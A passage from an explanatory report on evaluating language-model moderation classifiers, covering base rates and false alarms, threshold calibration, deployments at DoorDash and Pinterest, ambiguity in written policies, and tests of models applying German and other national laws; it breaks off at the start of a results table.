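| 1,000 items, half unsafe, one question each | 480 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
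| 988 posts, 24 unsafe, one question each | 23 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 988 posts, 24 unsafe, ten questions each | 23 | 315 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The developers' test resembles the first row because it asks one question per item and aims for a balance of violations and non-violations. A classifier with a 4% error rate would do very well on that test but would be unusable on Bluesky with these settings.

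The tests also differ in content and format. The developers' machine-written items are meant to show one harm clearly, which real posts often don't. Majumdar and colleagues put the whole Bluesky policy in a field that held a short instruction about context and strictness during Shieldstral's training, and the unfamiliar format may have caused some of the errors.

Shieldstral flagged 7% of the posts from verified organisations, about a fifth of the rate for ordinary users' posts. An operator who checked for false alarms on such polished material would expect far fewer flags than ordinary users' posts produced.

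### Verdicts that two readings of the policy can support

Models that received the same policy mostly agreed with each other. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had an agreement score of 0.78 on the moderated posts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Majumdar and colleagues asked both models to quote the rules behind their verdicts. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, Qwen never cited 47.5%, and neither model cited 40.1%.

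These figures don't prove that the models ignored half of the policy. The moderated posts cover nine labels, so the models had little reason to cite rules on copyright or ban evasion. The models also chose their quotations after giving the verdict, so the quotations may not reflect what produced it.

Gemma and Qwen tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a label and different rules when they disagreed. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the policy's ban on promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe, citing the same policy's protection for provocative political commentary.

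Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements separately, and each chose Gemma's decision, Qwen's, both or neither. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, the two reviewers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. They had a clearer preference on sexual content, choosing Gemma's "sexual" label over Qwen's "porn" in 89% of cases.

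The same team had reached a kappa of 0.81 when labelling the full benchmark, most of which is easy. Low agreement is to be expected on posts where two capable models disagreed, but it makes a benchmark's single reference label weak evidence of which model followed the policy.

### How much 24 unsafe posts can show

The random posts are the most realistic part of ModerationBench, but they contain only 24 violations. Gemini found 16 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its recall of roughly 47% to 82%. Bluesky's system found 3, with an interval of 4% to 31%. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of Gemini above Gemma is much less certain, because they found the same number of unsafe posts and differed by nine false alarms.

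Uncertain labels add to the problem. The two annotators initially disagreed on 31 random posts, more than the 27 the team finally judged unsafe, although some of these disagreements may have been about which label to apply rather than whether the post was unsafe. If five of Gemini's 13 false alarms were actually violations, its F1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.72.

The annotators were all co-authors on the study, not professional moderators. They judged each post without seeing the surrounding conversation or any linked pages, so a reply that was insulting only in context could be labeled safe.

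Majumdar and colleagues also reconstructed some of the enforcement details. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so for the labels that people apply, they drew on its transparency report. For the labels that Bluesky applies automatically, they had a language model turn Hive's documentation into policy points. The study therefore shows that detailed rules bring models into closer agreement with these annotators, but a platform's own moderators might judge the same posts differently.

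Pooling the four sets provides more violations but makes the sample less realistic. Mazzoni and Failla pooled them for a text version of the benchmark, which replaced images with machine-written descriptions, and 30% of their posts were unsafe. A classifier that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.46 on that mixture and 0.05 on the random posts.

### Setting a threshold

The arithmetic behind the Shieldstral result applies to any classifier. If a share p of posts break the policy, and the classifier has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

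precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When violations are rare, a classifier's false-positive rate matters far more than its recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from work at Pinterest. If one item in a thousand violates the policy and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, about half of the items the classifier flags are false alarms.

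To flag only 1% of safe posts when asking ten questions about each, an operator would have to raise Shieldstral's threshold until its false-positive rate per question fell from 3.9% to 0.1%. Majumdar and colleagues used only the default threshold, so their results don't show how many unsafe posts Shieldstral would still catch at a higher one.

One way to choose a threshold is conformal calibration, which *ConformalGuard* (2026) tests on phishing emails. The operator scores a batch of items known to be safe and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it. With a small correction for the size of the batch, this caps the expected false-positive rate on new items. A cap of 0.1% requires at least 999 safe examples. The guarantee holds only if new items resemble the batch, and a news event or a new group of users can suddenly change what people post.

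*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested Jev on software automation files, using written definitions of bad practice in place of a moderation policy. Jev's false-positive rate was 9.5% on the main benchmark and 14.9% on a separate historical collection. Thresholds tuned on the benchmark lowered F1 on the outside data.

Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that their guard model would decide at least 80% of development items itself and send the rest to reviewers. Without special calibration training, the model decided only 42% of PolicyGuardBench items and 41% of DynaBench items at that threshold. Reviewers would have had to handle nearly 60% of the items instead of the planned 20% or less.

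Some classifiers give the operator almost no way to adjust how strict they are. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that answers directly with one that first writes a reasoning trace. The reasoning model's answer was usually fixed before it gave the verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. With its false-positive rate capped at 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

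Published calibration scores can mislead as well. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in group b − confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of items in group b and N is the total. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found an overall error of 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful items alone it was only 0.03, but on harmless ones it was 0.73, because the model was confident about its many false alarms. On a platform where 97% of posts are harmless, the overall error would be close to the second figure. OLMo-2-7B had the best overall calibration of the ranked models and also missed the most violations. An operator should therefore measure calibration on its own mix of posts, and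 separately for safe and unsafe ones.

### DoorDash and Pinterest

Few companies publish figures on moderation systems in daily use. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes the system that checks messages between customers and couriers at DoorDash, a food delivery company. The first version had three stages. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model checked the rest and left 0.2% of all messages for a slower, more precise model, which scored each one from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

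After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million results to train a small classifier, which replaced the first two stages. According to a 2026 talk by Pereira, also titled *SafeChat*, the system handles more than four million messages a day. Messages that the small classifier gives an "unsafe" score above 0.5 go to the language model. This share is 0.2%, or about 8,000 messages a day, according to the article, but the talk gives it only as below 10%. DoorDash then acts according to severity. It censors a swear word, blocks an insult, and may cancel the order after a threat.

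This design keeps costs down, but it limits what a policy edit can do. The small classifier learned its standard in training, and messages it clears never reach the language model, which has the written instructions. DoorDash discovered this when the small classifier passed abusive messages containing abbreviations as safe. The language model might have understood them but never received them, so engineers had to retrain the classifier. When the company added a "disrespect" category to the language model's prompt, the category could apply only to messages the small classifier had already flagged. A customer with a similar system should test policy edits on the whole chain, including messages that the first stage would clear.

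Pereira reports that incidents involving verbal abuse fell by roughly half after the launch. This outcome is more useful than an accuracy score because it concerns harm to people. But the before-and-after comparison has no control group, and DoorDash does not report how many incidents occurred or how many harmless messages it blocked.

DoorDash's testing practices are easier to copy. It ran an outside image classifier for two weeks without acting on the results, found too many false alarms and rejected it. It also waited to automate action on voice calls until human reviewers were satisfied with the categories and thresholds. For tests on past data, Pereira recommends about 1,000 examples, because people get careless when they have to label more.

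Testing on a thousand examples can expose a bad prompt, but it can't establish a very low false-positive rate. If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 safe messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At four million messages a day, that rate would mean 12,000 false alarms.

Dobi and colleagues describe a Pinterest system that estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. It has run daily for over a year. To get more information from each label, the system samples widely seen and suspicious items more often, then corrects for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A language model labels the sample using a policy description that specialists have reviewed. Pinterest reports that this labelling takes about a fifteenth of the time and less than a tenth of the cost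 of human review alone, with decisions of similar quality.

Before relying on the model for a new policy, Pinterest compares it with the majority vote of three human labels per item. Afterwards it keeps estimating the model's recall and false-positive rate on fresh samples. If errors become too common, it corrects the measured share m:

true share = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, for example, a measured share of 0.19% corresponds to a true share of 0.1%. Pinterest is suspicious of sudden increases because false alarms inflate the estimate for a rare violation. Its specialists find that most false alarms are borderline items. Pinterest still counts them as errors, because the measurement has to follow the written policy, and uses them to tighten the prompt.

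## Unclear wording and disagreement between readers

When a classifier's verdict doesn't match the reference label, the classifier may have misread a clear rule, or the rule may not settle the case and the labeler chose another reasonable reading. Both problems lower the score by the same amount, but a better classifier fixes only the first, and fixing the second requires editing the policy.

Several careful readers can usually tell whether a classifier has misapplied a rule or the rule is unclear. If five people apply the rule separately and all disagree with the classifier, the classifier has probably misapplied it. If they split three to two, unclear wording is the more likely cause. Most of the annotator disagreements that Majumdar and colleagues recorded on the Bluesky posts involved rude, intolerant or threatening content.

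Unclear rules come in at least five kinds.

| Kind | Rule | A case it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vague threshold | "Keep self-promotion to a minimum." | A potter links to her shop in every fifth post |
| Undefined term | "No offensive content about protected groups." | An insult aimed at traffic wardens |
| Uncertain scope | "Do not share account numbers." | A customer posts his own |
| Colliding exceptions | "No graphic images, except in news. Pictures of children are fine, except graphic ones." | A news photograph of a wounded child |
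| Silence | "Students cannot use AI for their homework." | A student uses AI to quiz herself before a test |

The self-promotion rule is a real one from Reddit's Minecraft forum, where moderators enforce it at their discretion (*Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, 2026). The homework rule is an example from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026).

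### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that careful drafting can never remove all such doubt. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates share only some of a car's features, so whoever applies the rule has to decide whether they are similar enough to count. Hart called this uncertainty about how general words apply "open texture".

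Hart traced the problem to two human limits. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they don't fully know what they want. A town that bans cars to keep its park quiet has not decided whether children may drive electric toy cars there, because nobody thought of them. When one turns up, somebody has to weigh the children's pleasure against the quiet. If a customer's policy has such a gap, the classifier fills it, and the customer may never learn that the policy left the case undecided.

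Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the cases that seem plain. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller imagined a working truck used as a memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without knowing the rule's purpose. This is an argument for stating each rule's purpose in a policy. The evidence from Bluesky is less encouraging, since adding the platform's reasons to its detailed rules made models flag slightly more posts.

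### Three readings of "no medical advice"

Suppose a parenting forum has the rule "no medical advice" and three moderators read it differently. On the broad reading, the rule covers any statement about an illness or its treatment. On the personal reading, it covers only health recommendations to a particular person. On the prescription reading, it covers only advice to start, stop or change a prescribed medicine.

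| Post | Broad | Personal | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop taking the antidepressants your doctor gave you." | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| "For your back, I'd take ibuprofen." | Violation | Violation | Permitted |
| "Ibuprofen helps with back pain." | Violation | Permitted | Permitted |
| "You should see a doctor about that cough." | Violation | Violation | Permitted |

All three readings are defensible, yet the moderators agree on only one post. Two of the readings would also remove the advice to see a doctor, which the forum surely wants to keep. The forum could rewrite the rule like this:

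*A post breaks this rule if it tells a particular person to start, stop or change the dose of any medicine, including medicines sold without a prescription. General statements about medicines are allowed. Telling someone to see a doctor or pharmacist is always allowed.*

The moderators should now all remove the first two posts and keep the last two. To make that possible, the forum had to decide things the old wording left open, such as whether ibuprofen counts. Some cases are still borderline, like the reply "Ibuprofen always fixed mine" to someone with back pain.

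However, the rewritten rule permits "Ignore that lump, it's nothing", which could do far more harm than a tip about ibuprofen. That post would have broken the rule under the broad and personal readings. Hart warned that rigid definitions settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". The forum can extend the rule to diagnoses when such a post appears, but it should then check that the four posts above still get the right verdicts.

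### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Suppose two readers each match the author's intention in 90% of yes/no cases, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same calculation applies when one reader is a classifier and the other wrote the reference labels. The table compares labels from one such reader with labels chosen by a majority vote of three. The majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time.

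| Classifier matches the author's intention | Score against one reader's labels | Score against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 95% | 86% | 92% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% |

If a person labels 90% of a test set correctly, even a perfect classifier will match only 90% of those labels. A classifier that is also 90% accurate will match about 82%, assuming there are two possible labels and the classifier's errors are independent of the person's. A customer who sees that score might reject a classifier that reads the policy as well as the person who labelled the test.

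Readers who share a misunderstanding agree more often than this. If both make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every case but are still wrong on 10% of them. A classifier with the same misunderstanding would then score higher against their labels than a faithful one.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applying the same "constitution", a list of written principles for AI behaviour, agreed only 73% of the time. If the systems were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have matched the intended reading about 84% of the time.

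*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models agreed with a held-out coder on about 89% of texts where two other coders agreed, but on only 66% where those two disagreed. Much of the apparent model error therefore occurs on texts where people also disagree. Some of those disagreements may be due to a careless coder, so unclear instructions may not explain the whole gap.

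### Measuring how much a policy leaves open

Dong and colleagues measure ambiguity by having people apply a policy to cases. Each reader answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A reader who answers yes and then no gets a score of 1, and one who answers no and then yes gets 0. A reader who answers no to both, as many might for the student who quizzes herself, gets 0.5. If x is the average score, two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability 2x(1 − x). Doubling this gives a scale from 0 to 1:

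disagreement = 4 × x × (1 − x)

At x = 0.9, the chance of conflict is 18%, which matches the 82% agreement above, and the disagreement score is 0.36.

The score reaches 1 either when every reader is unable to tell what the policy implies or when half are sure that it permits the case and half are sure that it doesn't. Dong and colleagues can distinguish these situations by comparing the readers' individual scores, and they cite earlier work in which extra context reduced individual doubt while discussion reduced disagreement between people.

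To test the method, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a version of the legal test for incitement. Thirty people applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. Readers simulated by a language model with different personas ranked the policies somewhat as people did, with a correlation of 0.48. A measure of how concrete a policy's wording is had little relation to human disagreement.

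Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly also worked poorly. The researchers built a second set of policies whose decisive wording hid real disputes, and the direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Because the set was designed to expose this weakness, it doesn't show how often the problem arises. But a customer who asks a chatbot whether a policy is clear may get false reassurance. Having several people apply the policy to 20 awkward cases is a better test.

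### What Reddit moderators dispute

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit forums over five years. About one action in seven was on a comment where at least two moderators had taken opposite actions.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with unclear rules. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore a comment the bot had removed. One keyword filter for a banned topic removed a comment because it found "tren" inside "entrenched", which is not a plausible reading of the rule. However, the paper also attributes 54% of disputed actions to cases with only human moderators. That is hard to reconcile with the 87%, so the bots' share is uncertain.

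Reasons were recorded for only about a sixth of the comments, but they show which rules moderators disagreed about. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (organised disruption by members of another forum) were also more common among disputes, while moderators seldom disagreed about formatting or links. Applying a rule against trolling requires judging what the writer meant, whereas a limit on title length can be checked by counting characters.

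The researchers then gave six language models each forum's description and rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. The sample contained equal numbers of approvals and removals, so guessing would score about 0.5 on their measure, which averages F1 over the two outcomes. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot and 0.51 on disputes between humans only.

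The score of 0.51 is barely better than guessing, but unclear rules are only one possible reason. The model did equally badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot. It was also given each comment without the surrounding conversation, although almost 40% of the comments entered the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. The "correct" answer to a dispute was the last action taken. In disputes between two people, the moderator who reversed a decision had on average only 51 days more experience than the one who made it, which is little reason to assume the reversal was right.

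### Binocular Labeling

Chakrabarti and colleagues needed unambiguous policies to train CoPE, and they developed Binocular Labeling to find and repair unclear wording:

1. A person writes the main version of a policy.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies the result.
3. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 applies both versions to the same posts.
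4. People review only the posts whose labels differ, and keep whichever label fits the main version better.
5. They revise the main version to remove the ambiguity behind the mismatches.
6. They repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

Suppose each version flags 200 of 1,000 posts, with 170 flagged by both. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.85 whichever version is the reference, and people review only the 60 posts on which the versions disagree. If a revision raises the overlap to 182 posts, F1 rises to 0.91 and the process stops, although 9% of each version's flags still depend on the wording.

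A mismatch is good evidence of a problem, because only the policy's wording differed. A match is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. Suppose the author of a hate-speech policy did not mean "protected groups" to include occupations, but the tool treats them as included. The tool will flag the insult to traffic wardens under both versions, so nobody will review it. A tool that ignored the policy and flagged anything nasty would get an F1 of 1. The rewriting step can also hide a problem, because the model has to choose one meaning for an ambiguous phrase and may choose the one the tool would have applied anyway.

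Agreement between the versions therefore shows a shared interpretation, which may differ from the author's. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers apply in the same way, but their stopping rule compares two runs of a single tool. People did correct the remaining disagreements before training. A customer who borrows the method should also have the policy's author label a random sample of the matching posts. If 100 of them contain no errors, the error rate among the matches is probably below 3%. Having a person or an unrelated model apply the policy would also help.

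*AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) gives "this feels creepy" as an example of a standard that a machine may be unable to interpret. Willner, who co-developed CoPE, argues that drafting clear policies is now the main bottleneck in content labelling.

### Legal rules of interpretation

Courts use canons of interpretation to narrow the possible readings of unclear rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether canons also help language models. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude and asked five open models whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring replies to show a desire solely for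 humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges find that a reply complies, then

D = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

D is 0 when all judges agree, 0.72 when five judges split four to one, and 1 when the judges split evenly.

The researchers then told all five models to follow the same interpretive canon, trying 12 canons in all. These included a narrow reading of the text and a broad reading that considers its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no canon. The canons helped by varying amounts, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Hart had given a reason to expect limited gains, which is that canons are themselves general rules that need interpretation. All five models also leaned towards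 broad readings by default, so a customer who wants a narrow reading should ask for it.

In a second experiment, one model reworded the rules and another judged each new wording under all 12 canons in turn. The wordings with the least disagreement brought D close to zero. For a rule about torture, it fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The paper's list of revisions shows the original requiring replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and the new version requiring them not to "promote or condone" it. (The discussion elsewhere in the paper reverses the two.)

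The original and new rules impose different duties. A literal reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe plainly satisfies the new one. Nearly all ordinary replies satisfy the new rule, so judges will agree about them even if the hard cases are as unclear as before. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

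He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still miss what the rule-maker intended. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a journal feature that includes their study, lists as an open question how to refine rules without settling for consistency alone.

### Checking the policy-writing guide

The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, a group that develops open-source safety tools, recommends writing policies with headings and clear categories. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper by Palla and colleagues at Spotify, provides some evidence for this. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several styles and had it sort users' playlist requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. The model was most accurate when the policy had sections and bullet points, and least accurate when it was wordy. The test covered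 one small model and one kind of content, so other classifiers may respond differently.

A version with altered punctuation and a concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they led to different verdicts on some requests. A customer who rewords a policy should therefore count the verdicts that change as well as compare accuracy.

The guide's advice to keep policies to a few hundred tokens has weaker support. In the Spotify test, wordiness reduced accuracy, but adding facts and examples raised it on average. The effect of these additions varied by category. Detailed rules also helped on Bluesky. The content of the extra text seems to matter more than the token count, so a customer should cut repetition before cutting definitions and exemptions.

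The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", but none of these studies isolates their effect. Removing them is sensible, but Dong and colleagues found only a weak link between concrete words and agreement, which suggests that it won't be enough. Stating which rule takes precedence, as the guide advises, would settle the case of the wounded child in the news photograph. A model could still reach the wrong verdict, since models tested on SafePyramid often misapplied clearly written exceptions.

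The guide recommends a path to manual review for ambiguous cases, but its basic template allows only the answers 0 and 1. Its sample spam policy instead requires lowering the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but the policy's only levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4. An unclear message at level 2 would drop to level 1, which doesn't exist. Two careful readers could therefore reach opposite verdicts, one choosing level 0, which is allowed, and the other level 2, which is not.

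CoPE returns a score between 0 and 1, and ROOST's documentation, *Zentropi CoPE*, describes 0.5 as uncertain. An operator can send posts that score near 0.5 to human reviewers. But the score doesn't show whether the post is hard to judge or the rule is unclear, and a model may give a confident score to a post that people would disagree about.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that no prompt can replace the discussions and appeals through which communities work out what their rules mean. They warn that volunteers who stop applying the rules lose expertise and may start to write rules to suit the model. The argument is stronger for volunteer forums like those on Reddit than for large platforms where, as Chakrabarti and colleagues point out, most frontline reviewers aren't allowed to use discretion. A volunteer forum could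 let a classifier enforce its formatting and link rules, which moderators seldom dispute, and leave accusations of trolling to people.

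## Tests against the law of a particular country

A forum can rewrite one of its own rules if the rule is unclear, but it can't rewrite a statute, and courts decide what a statute means. Many platforms have to apply statutes to posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to make legal assessments of large volumes of content under strict deadlines, as von Cossel points out in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026). An operator can paste a statute into a classifier's policy, but a judge would use much more than the statute's wording to interpret it.

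### Law and facts missing from the prompt

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred. Von Cossel applies one variant of the offence to a post which says that "German potatoes", a slur for ethnic Germans, deserve to be wiped out. All three elements must be present:

1. The post must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures. This one calls for violence.
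2. It must target a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person because they belong to one. Germans are a national group. They also make up only about 90% of the country's residents, so they count as a section of the population.
3. It must be suited to disturbing the public peace. On von Cossel's reading this element fails, because a majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion.

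The post is therefore not punishable under this provision. A classifier given only the statute would probably label it punishable, because the argument about majorities comes from legal commentary. Von Cossel calls this a contested boundary case, so another German lawyer might disagree.

Some legal judgments depend on facts that a classifier can't get from the post. German law punishes insult (section 185), defamation (section 186) and knowingly false defamation (section 187). If a post says that the mayor took a bribe, the verdict depends on whether anyone can prove it and what the writer knew. CoPE's developers could leave rules about truth and intent out of its training, but a platform that applies defamation law has to consider both.

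### One image under two countries' laws

Before a classifier can apply a statute, someone has to decide which country's law governs the item. Language is a poor guide, since a post in German may come from Austria or Switzerland. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the jurisdiction a chatbot assumes depends on the language of the question, and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. *CourtGuard* (2026), a system in which two models argue about a possible violation before a third decides, has a prompt field for the name of a legal framework. The operator can easily change the name, but still has to work out which framework applies from account records or other information outside the post.

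Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague to an app, turns it into a realistic nude and keeps the image, knowing that she has not consented. The table follows Bailie's (2026) summary of national laws, prepared for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*.

| Step | England and Wales | Australia, federal law |
|---|---|---|
| State the offence | Intentionally creating or soliciting an intimate image of another person, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent | Transmitting a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult |
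| Test the conduct | He created the image intentionally: met | He sent it to nobody: not met |
| Test consent | She did not consent and he knew it: met | No need to decide |
| Verdict | Violation | No violation of this offence |

If he sends the image to a friend, the verdict under Australian law changes, and the offence can be more serious because he made the image himself. If he lives in the state of Victoria, he can be punished for making the image even if he never sends it. An operator that recorded only "Australia" would miss this.

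The example assumes that receiving the finished image from the app's server is not a "transmission", which a lawyer would have to check. The classifier also needs facts that are not in the image, including who made it, who received it and whether the woman agreed.

### German criminal law in the prompt

Most of the relevant experiments use German criminal law. In 2025, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall tested how much legal material a model needs to apply section 130. According to Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, the prompts ranged from the section's title, through its full or simplified text, to the offence broken down into separate questions. Models did better with the more abstract prompts than with the more concrete ones, but they were still well behind legal experts and barely matched laypeople who followed a written labelling scheme.

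Von Cossel used the same dataset, which contains 1,000 German posts. Two paid laypeople labelled each post on 15 legal elements, and a legal expert reviewed about a tenth of them. Von Cossel compared three methods:

- The model receives the post and the number of the provision.
- The model also receives the statute, definitions of each element and an explanation of how the elements combine, all in one prompt.
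- The model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each element, with notes from commentaries and court decisions, and an ordinary program combines the answers. This method is called Rulemapping.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on the 868 posts where the two laypeople agreed. The published rates imply that 80 of these posts were punishable, and the counts are calculated from that total.

| | Punishable posts found (of 80) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
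|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision number only | 73 | about 124 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Full legal material in one prompt | 79 | about 153 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Rulemapping | 67 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Asking separate questions reduced false alarms but missed 12 more violations than the single long prompt. Adding the legal material alone did not reduce false alarms. Some missed violations are inherent to the method of separate questions, because one wrong "no" on a required element clears the post. If a model recognised each of three required elements 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would find only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of violations.

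With this method, three of the six models, including GPT-4o, achieved precision of at least 0.80 and recall of at least 0.82. GPT-5 mini's recall fell to 0.14, and gpt-oss-120b's to 0.50. Because results vary this much between models, an operator that adopts this design needs to retest it before changing the underlying model.

The reference labels also inflate the results, because they leave out the 132 posts on which the laypeople disagreed, including many of the hard cases. On a separate set of 102 posts labelled by one expert, GPT-4o's precision with Rulemapping was 0.62. It found 8 of the 9 punishable posts, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 57% to 98%. It still did much better than the long prompt, with 5 false alarms instead of 22. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind Rulemapping, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

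The task covered only section 130(1), but most models without Rulemapping also flagged Holocaust denial, which section 130(3) bans separately. Some flagged posts that merely mentioned it. A platform that removed a post denying the Holocaust might be right under German law as a whole, but it would give the user the wrong legal ground. This is the same faithfulness error as flagging a post after the customer has deleted the rule against it.

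Some legal elements are much harder to recognise than others. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), which introduced the dataset, trained a separate model for each element. F1 was between 0.71 and 0.83 for recognising a group, a protected characteristic or incitement to violence. It was at most 0.11 for incitement to hatred and for attacks on individuals as members of a group. These were older models, but the pattern is consistent with the law, since recognising incitement to hatred requires more judgement than recognising a call for violence.

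### Insult and defamation

Gnadt and colleagues tested sections 185 to 187 on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant. The labels follow a scheme of six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the tweet targets someone whose honour the law protects and whether it contributes to a public debate. The scheme uses only the tweet's text, so it stops at disparaging factual claims, which a court would need evidence to judge. The researchers treated undecided steps as "not punishable", so a high score would mainly show that a model can recognise insults, and would be little evidence that it can recognise the two defamation offences.

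The researchers supplied the law in four forms. Each score is F1 averaged over the two outcomes, four open models and several ways of choosing examples.

| Legal material | Average score |
|---|---|
| Section numbers and titles | 0.534 |
| Description of the offences | 0.567 |
| All six decisions in one prompt | 0.559 |
| Six separate prompts | 0.592 |

Giving the models detailed law helped in this study, unlike in the one by Ludwig and colleagues, and splitting the decisions into separate prompts again worked best on average. However, the separate prompts also came with better examples, which one of the researchers had labelled step by step, so the improvement may not be due to the additional law alone. The strongest open model, Gemma 4 26B, did best with all six decisions in one prompt.

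That model's best precision was 0.445 and its recall 0.740. It found about 310 of the roughly 420 criminally relevant tweets and wrongly flagged about 390 others. The best versions of the other models missed between 26% and 57% of these tweets. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models can sort posts for human review but shouldn't moderate alone.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when it received the section titles and no examples, which is lower than the score of about 0.465 that a program would get by never flagging anything. With separate prompts and examples, GPT-5.5 scored 0.716. An operator takes a considerable risk by naming a statute and relying on a strong model to supply the rest.

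A simple program that copied the label of the most similar training tweet, without using any legal text, scored 0.644, higher than the best results of two of the four open models. Vocabulary evidently predicts many of the labels, so part of a model's score may come from recognising abusive words. Fine-tuning Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, raised its precision to 0.702 on the competition's test set, but the fine-tuned model missed 57% of violations there.

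General models can also err towards leniency. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) found that models were biased towards calling posts lawful rather than prosecutable, and that they often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the laws they were given. With von Cossel's prompts, most errors were too strict. To correct for a model's bias in advance, an operator has to know whether the model is too lenient or too strict on the statute in question.

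### Test cases generated from regulations

GuardSet-X covers far more rules. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it as *Poly-Guard*, with over 100,000 items based on more than 150 policy documents. These range from platforms' conduct rules to the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. An AI agent collected the documents, and GPT-4o helped extract more than 1,000 rules. Other language models then wrote texts that broke each rule, along with safe texts on the same topic.

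Each label therefore comes from the instruction that produced the text. If a model gets the GDPR wrong when writing a "violation", its error becomes the reference answer. The safe texts reverse the writer's intent, which makes intent explicit in the text, but in real cases the parties often dispute it.

Some section names are also easy to misread. The "law" section covers misuse of AI in legal practice, such as forged evidence, and draws on sources such as bar associations. It does not test whether a classifier can apply a criminal statute.

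Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models, mostly ones with fixed taxonomies.

| F1 (%) | Social media, three kinds | EU AI Act | GDPR |
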